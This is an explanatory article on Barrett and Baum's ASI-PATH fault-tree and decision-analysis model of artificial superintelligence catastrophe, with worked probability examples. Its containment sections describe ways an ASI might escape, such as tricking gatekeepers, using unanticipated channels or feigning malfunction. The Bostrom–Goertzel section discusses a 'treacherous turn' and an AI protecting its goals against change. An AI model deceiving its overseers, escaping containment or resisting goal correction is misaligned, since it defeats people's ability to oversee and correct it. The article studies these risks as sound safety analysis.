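# Barrett and Baum's risk and decision analysis of superintelligence development

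## The ASI-PATH model and the methods behind it, 2013 to 2016

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means artificial intelligence far more intelligent than humans across a broad range of domains. The statistician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Some later writers feared an ASI catastrophe, in which an ASI takes control from humanity and then causes a global disaster, possibly human extinction. In the mid-2010s, two risk analysts, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, asked which steps could lead from building ASI to such a catastrophe, and at which of those steps people could intervene.

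Barrett and Baum met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, and in 2011 they founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a nonprofit think tank that studies events that could seriously harm or destroy civilization. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI safety, recommended a grant of $100,000 for their ASI project, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*. They proposed to model the steps by which people might build ASI, estimate how likely each step is, and calculate how much various actions would help.

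The grant helped pay for the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH). Barrett and Baum (2017) present it in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* as a diagram of causes with possible countermeasures attached. They had a near-final version ready in April 2016. Their companion book chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), uses a simpler diagram and focuses on how to estimate the probabilities and choose between countermeasures. Both works use tools from engineering.

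### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a bad outcome, the "top event", back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Each event or condition is a node, with its causes in the layer below, and logic gates connect the layers. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do, while an OR gate requires at least one of them. A NOT gate reverses a condition.

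Suppose a cellar floods if heavy rain falls AND its pump fails, and the pump fails if it loses power OR its motor breaks. If the two pump faults are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the pump works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails with probability 0.19. If the probability of heavy rain is 0.5, the cellar floods with probability 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.10. AND gates multiply probabilities, so each added condition lowers the total, whereas each condition added to an OR gate raises it.

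An influence diagram shows how decisions and uncertain events affect later events. Its random-variable nodes stand for things its users don't control, and its decision nodes stand for things somebody can choose. Arrows run from each node to whatever it affects. In the cellar example, "buy a generator" would be a decision node with an arrow to "the pump loses power". If the generator cuts the probability of losing power from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of a flood falls from about 0.10 to about 0.05, and the owner can compare this with the effect of spending the same money on a better motor. Barrett and Baum wanted to make this kind of comparison for ASI.

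Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, to study the safety of the launch control system for Minuteman missiles (Rausand 2005). Analysts then used and extended them in WASH-1400, the American study of nuclear reactor safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards that study as a watershed and treats probabilistic risk assessment as a vital part of its work on power plant safety.

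### A trial run on nuclear war

Barrett and Baum had already used a fault tree to study a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launch missiles in reply. They based their model of both countries on the American warning procedure. A signal from one sensor system leads to a first conference, at which operators investigate. If a second sensor system corroborates the signal, a second conference follows. If confidence in the threat is high, a third conference brings in the president, who must decide whether to launch and must do so before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. During a crisis, an unresolved alarm from the first stage might be enough to reach the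 president.

The mathematics follows the gates. Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate. Let alarms of type *i* arrive *x*ᵢ times a year, and let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability of each further condition *j* that must hold before such an alarm ends in a launch. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is then

*x* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ × Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ),

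and the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*). The sum does the work of the OR gates and the product does the work of the AND gates.

Some inputs came from records, such as the 43 to 255 first-stage alarms that the American system produced each year from 1977 to 1983. Other inputs had no positive cases to draw on, since no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. For these the team started from a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and updated it on the number of occasions, *n*, when the event could have happened and did not. The average of the resulting distribution is 1/(*n* + 2), so eight uneventful occasions give an estimate of 0.1. The team noticed that if false alarms are rarer than assumed, fewer alarms have passed without a launch, so the estimated danger of each alarm goes up and the total risk falls less than one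 would expect.

Across 10,000 random draws from the input ranges, the mean yearly probability was 0.02 and the median 0.009, with a 90 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold range. The team advised readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values, and the comparison of countermeasures does look more reliable than the overall estimate. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median fell from 0.009 to 0.003. If both lowered their alert level half the time, it fell to 0.005. The submarine measure also reduced the risk more when the team assumed that a mistaken launch could happen only in a crisis, an assumption that halved the mean risk.

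Barrett and Baum had much less to work with for ASI. There are no years of logged near misses, so *n* = 0 and the formula returns its starting assumption, an average of one half. As Baum told Kumar, "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before." Barrett and Baum could still collect the arguments scattered through the literature and arrange them in a tree.

### Six conditions for catastrophe

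The scenario that ASI-PATH models comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Humans build a seed AI, an initial AI that can start improving itself. It produces a more capable successor, which produces a still more capable one, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the rise from seed AI to ASI is called the takeoff. A takeoff is hard if it is too fast for humans to intervene, and soft otherwise. The ASI then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and uses it in a way that causes catastrophe.

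Barrett and Baum break this into six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A takeoff that ends in ASI is possible.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so that the ASI gains decisive strategic advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Conditions 1 to 3 describe how an ASI comes to hold decisive power, and conditions 4 to 6 describe why it would use that power disastrously. Several are disputed. On the first, the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2012 that it is far from certain humans could ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, let alone one that could build something smarter. On the fifth, some writers think that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative for game-theoretic reasons. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro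 argued in 2008, by contrast, that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, and that even an AI whose only goal was to play good chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. On the sixth, which concerns deterrence, Bostrom holds that nobody could deter an ASI with decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, this condition is always met.

AND gates connect all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy put the first numbers into the model in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), where they wrote that the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, the probability of catastrophe is below 0.02, and if each has a probability of 0.9, it is 0.53.

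Multiplying the conditions' probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, or if each probability already takes the other conditions as given. ASI-PATH contains at least one strong connection between its branches. An early seed AI would run on weaker hardware, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain, but people would also have less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The date of the seed AI therefore shifts the probabilities of the third and fourth conditions in opposite directions. Barrett and Baum discuss this connection in their text, but the tree has no node for it.

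### Creating the seed AI

The model breaks three of the six conditions down further. It gives two main routes to creating a seed AI, plus a catch-all for any others. One route is whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain, which requires three steps to succeed: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital representation, and running the simulation. Emulation may need less theoretical insight than other approaches because the brain's design already exists.

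The other route is an AI of novel design. This could be an artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as a human in all respects, which might emerge from a network of lesser AIs. It could be a specialist, below human level at most things but very good at programming and AI research. It could also be "neuromorphic", copying only part of the brain and perhaps reproducing human patterns of thought without human motivations. The last node covers other novel designs.

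The first of the model's five interventions, review boards, applies to this branch. The boards would assess the riskiness of particular research projects and could stop them, steer money away from them or set rules for publication. The proposal follows the US government's review of biomedical research that others could misuse. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the boards to every bottom node in this branch, because boards might work well for neuromorphic AI, which could require large dedicated projects, but badly for an AI that emerges from infrastructure such as the internet. Any board could also misjudge the risk or miss a secret project, and a national board may have no authority over foreign projects.

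### Containing it

Containment is any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The two kinds are takeoff limits, which stop the seed AI or its successors from reaching superintelligence through self-improvement, and superintelligence containment, which restrains an ASI that already exists.

Takeoff limits can fail through a hard or soft takeoff, and Barrett and Baum give each the same three variants: the AI gets more hardware, develops faster hardware, or develops smarter software. Containment fails if the developers don't try to contain the ASI, or if it escapes. It might escape by persuading or tricking its gatekeepers, finding a channel to the outside world that nobody anticipated, or pretending to malfunction so that somebody switches the containment off.

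Four interventions act on this branch:

- Human enhancement, for instance through brain-computer interfaces, attaches to the three variants of soft takeoff. Enhanced humans might keep pace with a slowly improving AI, though the technology may not arrive in time, and enhanced humans could also build an unsafe ASI themselves.
- Review boards appear a second time, at the node for an ASI without containment, since they could require projects to have some.
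- Confinement attaches to the node for escape. It is containment built into the AI system itself, such as cutting it off from outside networks or designing it only to answer questions.
- AI enforcement, in which some AIs restrain others, attaches to the same node. The enforcing AIs must be both able and motivated to do the job.

Barrett and Baum describe the gate at the top of this branch inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. Their next sentence restates this as a seed AI taking off *and* the resulting ASI being free of containment. If each barrier fails independently with probability 0.5, containment as a whole fails with probability 0.75 under OR and 0.25 under AND.

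Barrett and Baum almost certainly meant AND. Under OR, a project that stopped its AI from ever becoming superintelligent would still count as a containment failure if it had no means of holding an ASI, even though there would be no ASI to hold. The later paper by Baum and colleagues also supports AND. It defines containment as either limiting self-improvement or stopping the ASI from gaining the advantage, so containment fails only if both measures fail.

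### Making its goals safe

Barrett and Baum are least confident about the fourth condition, and they offer two ways of drawing it. One starts by sorting approaches to the problem into three categories. Some researchers want a mathematical proof, before launch, that the AI's goals are safe or will at least stay the same as it improves itself. Others would skip the proof and train the AI with rewards and punishments during takeoff, which works only if the takeoff is soft. The third category covers all other approaches.

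Each approach can fail because nobody attempts it, the theory behind it is wrong, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each type of failure can happen before or during takeoff. Three approaches, five types of failure and two phases make 30 bottom nodes. The remaining intervention, encouraging research into ASI safety, has a separate link to each of them.

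The model has 30 links because money or encouragement may do much more good in some places than in others. For example, it might be fairly easy to persuade developers to at least attempt a proof before launch, but hopeless to repair a faulty theory of training once takeoff has begun, because there may be no time. This is sensible, but using this part of the model would require 30 estimates of how much research lowers a probability, on top of the 30 probabilities themselves, and it is hard to see where those numbers would come from.

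None of the five interventions is linked to hard takeoff, where even enhanced humans would be too slow, or to the first, fifth or sixth condition. Barrett and Baum present their links as examples, not as a complete list, so the missing links do not mean they thought nothing could be done there.

### "AND/OR?" gates

The alternative drawing of the fourth condition starts from specific safety measures. Four are built into the seed AI before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and a catch-all category for other built-in measures. Further measures are applied during takeoff. Barrett and Baum did not know how these measures combine, so they connected them with gates marked "AND/OR?". The gates mark uncertainty about the structure of the tree, which is distinct from the uncertainty about probabilities that is routine in risk analysis.

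The nodes stand for failures. With an AND gate, the branch fails only if all four built-in measures fail, so one success is enough to prevent failure. With an OR gate, any single failure makes the branch fail, so all four measures must succeed. Suppose each measure fails independently with probability 0.5. Changing the gate from AND to OR then raises the branch's probability of failure from 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, even though the estimates for the individual measures stay the same.

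A second "AND/OR?" gate connects the built-in measures to those taken during takeoff. If the takeoff measures also fail with probability 0.5, there are four possible results:

| Gate joining the four built-in measures | Gate joining built-in and takeoff measures | Probability that human attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.03 |
| AND | OR | 0.53 |
| OR | AND | 0.47 |
| OR | OR | 0.97 |

Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could give each combination its own probability. With equal weights the average here is 0.50, but this single figure leaves out most of the useful information in the table. The results also depend on the independence assumption. If the four built-in measures always failed together, perhaps because they all rested on the same mistaken theory, the first gate would make no difference and that branch would fail with probability 0.5 either way.

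The paper's examples suggest that the true structure may be a mixture of AND and OR. Safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, whereas an AI that is open to training may not need safe or stable goals at the start. Taken literally, and without the catch-all, these examples imply that the branch fails only if the AI is closed to training and its goals are either unsafe or unstable. If each of these three conditions has a probability of 0.5, the branch fails with a probability of 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38. This calculation supports Barrett and Baum's view that the right combination of safety measures is a key uncertainty for future research.

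### What the model leaves out

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined and take no side on which concept of safe AI is best. They do assume, "without committing our own views", that an ASI with decisive strategic advantage is not a catastrophe in itself, so humanity could lose control of its future without the top event occurring. They admit that this assumption is contestable. For someone who regards permanent loss of control as catastrophic, only the first three of the six conditions are needed, so the probability of catastrophe is at least as high. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, the result rises from under 0.02 to about 0.13.

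The model also covers only AI that improves itself recursively. It excludes ASI that humans build directly and takeovers by AI that never went through a takeoff. Any probability calculated with ASI-PATH would therefore apply to one kind of disaster, not to AI catastrophe in general.

ASI-PATH 1.0 does not produce a probability. Each node is either true or false. Barrett and Baum thought many of the parameters were too uncertain to quantify without much more research, and they called the model version 1.0 because they expected to revise it. They described quantifying it as a delicate task that should still be done, with care.

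## The 2017 chapter on estimating the risk, and the first numbers

In their book chapter, Barrett and Baum explain how an analyst could obtain the probabilities missing from ASI-PATH. They write that people could reduce the risk by building safety mechanisms into the ASI or by managing how humans research and develop it. They concentrate on the human process because it resembles the development of other new technologies, for which risk analysts already have methods. Barrett had worked on the risks of one such technology, synthetic biology.

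Barrett and Baum argue for formal methods because people often judge risks badly without them. For example, after a near miss, people tend to expect less future danger if they think of it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they think of the same event as a disaster that almost happened.

### A simpler fault tree

The chapter's fault tree has four main conditions, joined by an AND gate: ASI is physically possible, somebody builds one, it gains decisive strategic advantage, and it acts unsafely. The second condition is met if humans build an ASI directly OR build a seed AI that becomes one through recursive self-improvement. The fourth is met if the ASI's goals are unsafe AND nothing deters it.

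The chapter's main addition to ASI-PATH, which covers only recursive self-improvement, is the direct route. Suppose the direct route has a probability of 0.2, the recursive route has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. The probability that somebody builds an ASI is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, whereas ASI-PATH would include only the 0.5. In other respects the chapter's tree is cruder. It has no branch for containment, it does not distinguish between human attempts to make the AI's goals safe and the AI's own changes to those goals, and it includes no interventions.

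The chapter and the April 2016 version of the ASI-PATH paper are separate works, and neither cites the other. Barrett and Baum probably wrote the chapter first. The latest retrieval date in its reference list is May 2014, and they finished the original version of the ASI-PATH paper in August 2015, according to the preprint repository SSRN. Baum and colleagues later cited both texts as sources for ASI-PATH, which makes the relationship easy to misread.

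### Event trees and the date of a breakthrough

An event tree starts from the present and branches forward to possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. The chapter's simplest example has two branches, one where ASI is fundamentally possible, with probability *p*, and one where it is not, with probability 1 − *p*. Whether ASI is possible is already fixed and doesn't depend on any future chance event, so the probability expresses how uncertain people are about it.

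A larger tree shows when an intellectual breakthrough might lead to ASI, with one branch for each year from 2015 to 2100. The probabilities of these 86 branches, plus the probability of a later breakthrough or none at all, must add up to 1.

In practice an analyst would choose a curve instead of 86 separate numbers. Barrett and Baum mention several that other forecasters had proposed, including a Pareto distribution for the arrival date of ASI. Under a Pareto distribution, the longer people have already waited, the longer they should expect to go on waiting. The analyst would also need to update the forecast as time passes. If the branches for 2015 to 2019 held 5 percent of the probability and no breakthrough came in those years, the analyst would delete those branches and divide each remaining probability by 0.95.

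The yearly tree suits what Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had called "insight", a breakthrough that brings fast, transformative progress. They contrasted it with "grind", the repeated use of established techniques, as when chipmakers steadily lower the price of computing power or neuroscientists produce more detailed brain scans. Analysts can extrapolate from past progress made by grind, such as the growth of computer performance, which is fairly straight on a logarithmic scale. But forecasters use such extrapolations mainly for short periods, such as a year, while ASI might be decades away and insight may leave no trend to extrapolate.

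### A race between ASI and safety

The date of ASI matters because Barrett and Baum describe the risk as a race. Either society develops safety measures before it develops ASI, or a catastrophe follows. To estimate the risk, an analyst therefore needs two forecasts, one for ASI and one for safety. Let *a*ₜ be the probability that ASI arrives in year *t*, and let *u*ₜ be the probability that safety measures are not ready if it arrives then. The probability of catastrophe is

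*P* = Σₜ (*a*ₜ × *u*ₜ).

Suppose, for simplicity, that ASI can arrive this century only in 2040, 2060 or 2080:

| Year ASI arrives | Probability of arrival | Probability that safety is not ready | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 2060 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2080 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The total risk is 0.35. The 2040 date contributes the most, although ASI is more likely to arrive in 2060. If safety research moves 20 years ahead of schedule, the three probabilities of being unready fall to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the risk drops to 0.18. Delaying ASI by 20 years has the same effect, provided that safety research keeps its original pace during the delay. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying increasingly capable AI, a delay would slow them too and reduce the risk less.

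The race model is more pessimistic than the fault tree, in which an ASI with unsafe goals might still fail to gain decisive strategic advantage or might be deterred. To account for those possibilities, an analyst would multiply each term of the sum by the probability that neither prevents catastrophe. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that the sum is also hard to estimate in practice, because several models already projected when ASI might arrive, but models of when safety measures might be ready, which the sum also requires, were less developed.

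### Asking the experts

No data exist for many of these quantities. An analyst could use a uniform distribution, as in the nuclear war study, but the result then depends on how the analyst draws the tree. If "containment fails" is a single node, its average probability is 0.5. If the analyst splits it into two independent barriers that must both fail, and gives each a uniform distribution, the average falls to 0.25, even though nobody has learned anything new about containment.

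Barrett and Baum therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Regulators still use it. Xing and Morrow's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that expert judgment is often needed when data are sparse or an issue is too complex to model accurately.

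AI forecasting had a poor record by this standard. Armstrong and Sotala had found that experts' predictions were often substantially wrong, and many consisted of a single date. Barrett and Baum recommend asking for a probability distribution instead, so that an expert who says "2050" also has to say how likely 2030 and 2090 are. This helps only if the distributions reflect the experts' actual uncertainty, and Meyer and Booker warn in their 1990 manual, *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, that they usually don't. In one worked example, they treat a range that an expert considers 90 percent likely to contain the answer as only 40 percent likely to contain it.

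In the chapter, Barrett and Baum suggest dividing the work between experts on ASI and experts on technology forecasting, because people with one kind of expertise may lack the other. ASI experts would help design the model, for instance by naming the major technical steps on the way to ASI, and forecasting experts would estimate how much time and money such steps usually take. Barrett and Baum also want models to include intermediate steps, so that people can check some of the forecasts long before ASI arrives.

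### Combining their answers

When experts disagree, an analyst can combine their estimates mathematically. Barrett and Baum describe a method for beta distributions, which are a common way of expressing uncertainty about a probability. Each expert *i* expresses an opinion as if it came from experience, as *y*ᵢ occurrences of the event in *n*ᵢ trials. The trials can be imaginary. A larger *n*ᵢ means a more confident opinion. As Meyer and Booker show in a worked example, the analyst then adds up the experts' figures:

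*y*′ = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ and *n*′ = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ.

The combined estimate is *y*′/*n*′. Suppose one expert's opinion is equivalent to 2 occurrences in 10 trials, or 0.2, and another's to 12 in 30, or 0.4. The combined opinion is 14 in 40, or 0.35. This is higher than the simple average of 0.30 because the second expert is more confident and so has more influence. An analyst who trusts the first expert more can give that expert's opinion extra weight. Doubling the first expert's figures to 4 in 20, for example, gives 16 in 50, or 0.32.

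The method treats the two opinions as separate bodies of evidence. If both experts have read the same few books about ASI, the analyst counts the same evidence twice and ends up too confident.

Combining opinions this way also works badly when experts fundamentally disagree. If one expert's opinion is equivalent to 1 in 10 and the other's to 9 in 10, the combined opinion is 10 in 20, a distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.11. Most of the probability is then near the middle, where neither expert thinks the answer lies.

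For this reason Barrett and Baum advise combining judgments only when the experts share roughly the same basic assumptions. Otherwise the analyst should keep the views separate, find out which inputs matter most, and show how the result depends on them. An example from Meyer and Booker shows the value of asking why experts disagree. Six of seven experts estimate the probability of a rare event at 0.0001 or less, but the seventh says 0.1, which raises the average about 300-fold, to 0.014. The seventh expert had assumed large changes in temperature, which the question was not meant to include, and no system of weights would have revealed this.

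### Bostrom against Goertzel

The first numbers for ASI-PATH came in December 2017 from Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They took three disagreements between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticised *Superintelligence* in two papers, and matched each to one of the model's six conditions.

They matched containment to a disagreement about whether humans could tell that an AI has bad values while it is still weak enough to stop. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realises that humans would shut it down if they knew its real goals, behaves well until it is strong enough, and then takes over. Goertzel thinks an AI less intelligent than humans would struggle to keep up such a complicated lie, and would probably behave badly before it had even learned what humans object to. Baum and colleagues call this early misbehaviour the "sordid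 stumble".

On whether humans can make the AI's goals safe, Bostrom argues that it is easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one resembling human values. Goertzel, drawing on Sotala, replies that AI systems are learning increasingly complex things, so human values may be harder to learn than most concepts but not extraordinarily hard. Baum and colleagues add that almost all humans have broadly acceptable values but almost none could take over the world, so acquiring good values may also be the easier of the two tasks for an AI. They concede that this may not hold for minds very different from human ones.

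The last disagreement is about whether an AI would make its own goals safe. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because a future self with different goals would not pursue its current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He admits that values this abstract could be compatible with outcomes humans would find abhorrent. Convergence could also lead an AI to abandon good values its makers had given it.

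Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then gave it a weight for how plausible they found it:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
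| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Baum and colleagues inferred these figures from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings. They kept the gap on containment small because spotting bad values is only one part of containing an AI. They favoured Goertzel on this point because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were "nowhere near capable of outwitting humans with a web of lies". They sided with Bostrom on the last row because they saw no reason for all AIs to converge on one set of values.

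They set the other three probabilities to 1: that a takeoff to ASI is possible, that humans create a seed AI, and that nothing deters the ASI. Multiplying the weighted figures gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Bostrom's positions alone give 0.51, and Goertzel's alone give 0.10. Weighting the two men equally gives 0.26.

### Why equal weights give 0.26 and not 0.31

The average of 0.51 and 0.10 is about 0.31, so one might expect equal weights to give that answer. The difference comes from the order of the calculation. Baum and colleagues average the two positions on each condition and then multiply:

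0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26.

This treats the three disagreements as independent, with each man equally likely to be right on each one. There are eight possible results, each with a probability of one eighth. Bostrom is right about everything in one, Goertzel is right about everything in another, and each is right about something in the other six. Those six mixed cases have an average risk of about 0.24, which lowers the total. Averaging the two men's final answers leaves out the mixed cases, because it gives each man a one-half chance of being right about everything.

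The same problem arises whenever people average probabilities. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that two experts may each regard two events as independent, but the events will usually not be independent under the average of the experts' probabilities.

Which calculation is better depends on whether the disagreements are connected, and they probably are, at least partly. An observer who learned that Bostrom was right about how hard it is to give an AI human values might well find his other warnings more believable. The equal-weight answer would then fall between 0.26 and 0.31. The gap between those figures is small compared with the study's other uncertainties, but it would grow with more conditions or sharper disagreements.

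### How much the numbers are worth

Baum and colleagues list serious weaknesses in their estimate of 0.25. They had no justification for setting three probabilities to 1, and thought the probability of anybody creating a seed AI was probably far lower than 1. If it were 0.1, the estimate would fall to 0.025. Bostrom and Goertzel might both be wrong, and other positions could move the estimate almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk also depends on the particular AI and on how hard people try to make it safe.

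They also admit that they put little effort into the estimates and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Since the probabilities are multiplied together, one very low value would make the total very low, so 0.25 could be too high by several orders of magnitude. It could be too low by at most a factor of four, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

These weaknesses weaken the study's conclusion that the two men seem to agree that ASI is a major risk. Baum and colleagues reached it because they considered even Goertzel's 0.10 extremely high, but that figure also assumes that humans will certainly create a seed AI. The exercise also doesn't fully follow the chapter's advice on elicitation, since the modellers chose every value themselves and used single values instead of distributions. They recommended formal expert surveys as a next step.

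Their defence is that the details of the analysis are more informative than the totals. The comparison between Bostrom and Goertzel supports this. Bostrom's risk is about five times Goertzel's, and that ratio doesn't depend on the values of the three conditions set to 1, provided they are the same for both men. The ratio is the product of a factor of 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, and 1.9 for the AI's own changes to its goals. On these figures, finding out whether the treacherous turn is realistic would change the estimate rather little. Giving full weight to Bostrom's view of it would have raised Baum and colleagues' total only from 0.25 to 0.30, whereas accepting his view of how hard it is to give an AI safe goals would have raised it to 0.42.

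## The 2017 chapter on choosing between interventions

Barrett and Baum estimate the risk to help people decide what to do about it. In their chapter, they group the possible policies into three categories, which are broader than the five interventions in ASI-PATH.

### Regulation, covert action and safety research

Governments and companies could regulate ASI research within their own jurisdictions, and use treaties or trade agreements to bring in others. Regulation could restrict risky projects, but it could also be costly and delay harmless work. Barrett and Baum doubt that everyone would agree to and enforce the rules, so risky research could continue wherever the rules did not apply.

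Security agencies could act covertly against risky projects, as states have reportedly done against other kinds of research. This might slow a dangerous project for a while, but it could also provoke a public backlash and make the project's leaders more determined. It could also give developers a reason to hide their work, which would make regulation less effective because regulators cannot inspect projects they don't know about.

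Governments, companies and foundations could pay for research on safety measures, which would make it more likely that the measures are ready before ASI is built. But researchers did not agree on what a safe ASI would be or how to build one, and some safety measures might take longer to develop than ASI.

Regulation and covert action mainly affect whether and when somebody builds an ASI, while safety research mainly affects whether the ASI acts unsafely. Different decision makers also control these policies, since a foundation can fund research but cannot sign a treaty. Barrett (2017) identifies this as a practical obstacle in *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on global catastrophic risk (GCR) in general. No single, well-funded actor has reducing such risks as its main goal. Many actors each have a limited budget, a limited area of responsibility and other goals.

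### Putting a value on the outcome

A decision analysis needs options and objectives. There are infinitely many options, including doing nothing, so the analyst has to pick a few that each represent an important class. The chapter's examples are safety research and relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop ASI.

The objectives are harder to handle. Analysts often put them all on one scale, such as money, to weigh lives saved against dollars spent and calculate an expected value for each option. Others keep the objectives separate and look for options that do fairly well on all of them. Barrett and Baum see two complications for ASI.

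The ASI itself might matter morally. Many ethical theories value the preferences or experiences of all sentient beings, so those of a sentient ASI would arguably count too. That could change how the options compare, because relinquishment would prevent such a being from existing and confinement might make its existence worse. Barrett and Baum do not try to settle whether an ASI could be sentient.

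The other complication is the size of the stakes. Published estimates of the value of preventing human extinction ranged from $600 trillion to infinity, and Barrett and Baum add that an ASI that solved society's problems could be worth at least as much.

The $600 trillion comes from the American judge Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains the calculation. Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled this to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000. Conventional estimates put a life in a rich country at a few million dollars, but Posner reduced the value a hundredfold for risks with a probability below one in a million. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for this reduction persuasive.

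Because of the reduction, Posner's figures have the strange result that an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people costs five times as much as one that kills everybody. He considers the smaller strike likely enough to use $2 million per life, which brings its cost to $3 quadrillion. With a more conventional value per life, extinction would cost 40 to 100 times as much as in his figures, or $24 to $60 quadrillion.

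One argument for the infinite values is the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which concerns uncertainty with a "fat tail", where extreme losses remain fairly probable. Suppose that each time the size of a possible loss doubles, its probability only halves. Every doubling then adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. But an infinite value is little use for choosing between policies, because any policy that reduces the probability of extinction is then worth an infinite amount, and a tiny reduction is worth as much as a large one.

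Estimates also depend on how much weight an analyst gives to people who do not exist yet. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh gives an example in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). If the analyst discounts future lives at 5 percent a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

### Fixing the objective instead

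Barrett and Baum suggest avoiding these disputes with cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed objective. If the objective is to avoid an ASI catastrophe, someone who values that at $600 trillion and someone who values it at infinity can use the same analysis, because both want to reduce the risk as much as possible with limited resources.

Barrett and Baum compare relinquishment with safety research, without numbers. If the major governments gave up ASI, the risk might fall greatly. But enforcement could be expensive, and society would lose the benefits of ASI and of related, narrower kinds of AI. Both drawbacks would also make governments less likely to choose relinquishment. Safety research might reduce the risk too, at a much smaller cost, so it could be more cost-effective, "depending on the details".

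An example with invented figures shows how much the details matter. Suppose the four main conditions in the chapter's fault tree have these probabilities: 0.8 that ASI is possible, 0.5 that somebody builds one, 0.5 that it gains decisive strategic advantage, and 0.5 that it acts unsafely. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Suppose also that safety research costs $1 billion and lowers the last probability to 0.4, while relinquishment costs $20 billion and lowers the probability that somebody builds an ASI to 0.1.

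| Option | Cost | Remaining risk | Reduction in percentage points | Points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 10% | 0 | – |
| Safety research | $1 billion | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| Relinquishment | $20 billion | 2% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Both | $21 billion | 1.6% | 8.4 | 0.4 |

Research reduces risk five times as much per dollar as relinquishment. But research alone is not enough to get the risk below 5 percent, and relinquishment is the cheapest option that is. To reach 5 percent without relinquishment, researchers would have to halve the probability that an ASI acts unsafely, from 0.5 to 0.25.

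The value of research also depends on what else people do. Research removes 2 points of risk on its own, but only 0.4 once relinquishment is in place, because an ASI is then much less likely to be built. Adding the separate reductions from research and relinquishment would give 10 points, wrongly implying that no risk remained.

In his 2017 paper, Barrett suggests carrying out the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out or the risk reaches a target. With the figures above and a 5 percent target, this means paying for research, which leaves the risk at 8 percent, and then paying for relinquishment. The total is $21 billion, although relinquishment alone would have met the target for $20 billion. The procedure is easy to use but does not always find the cheapest combination.

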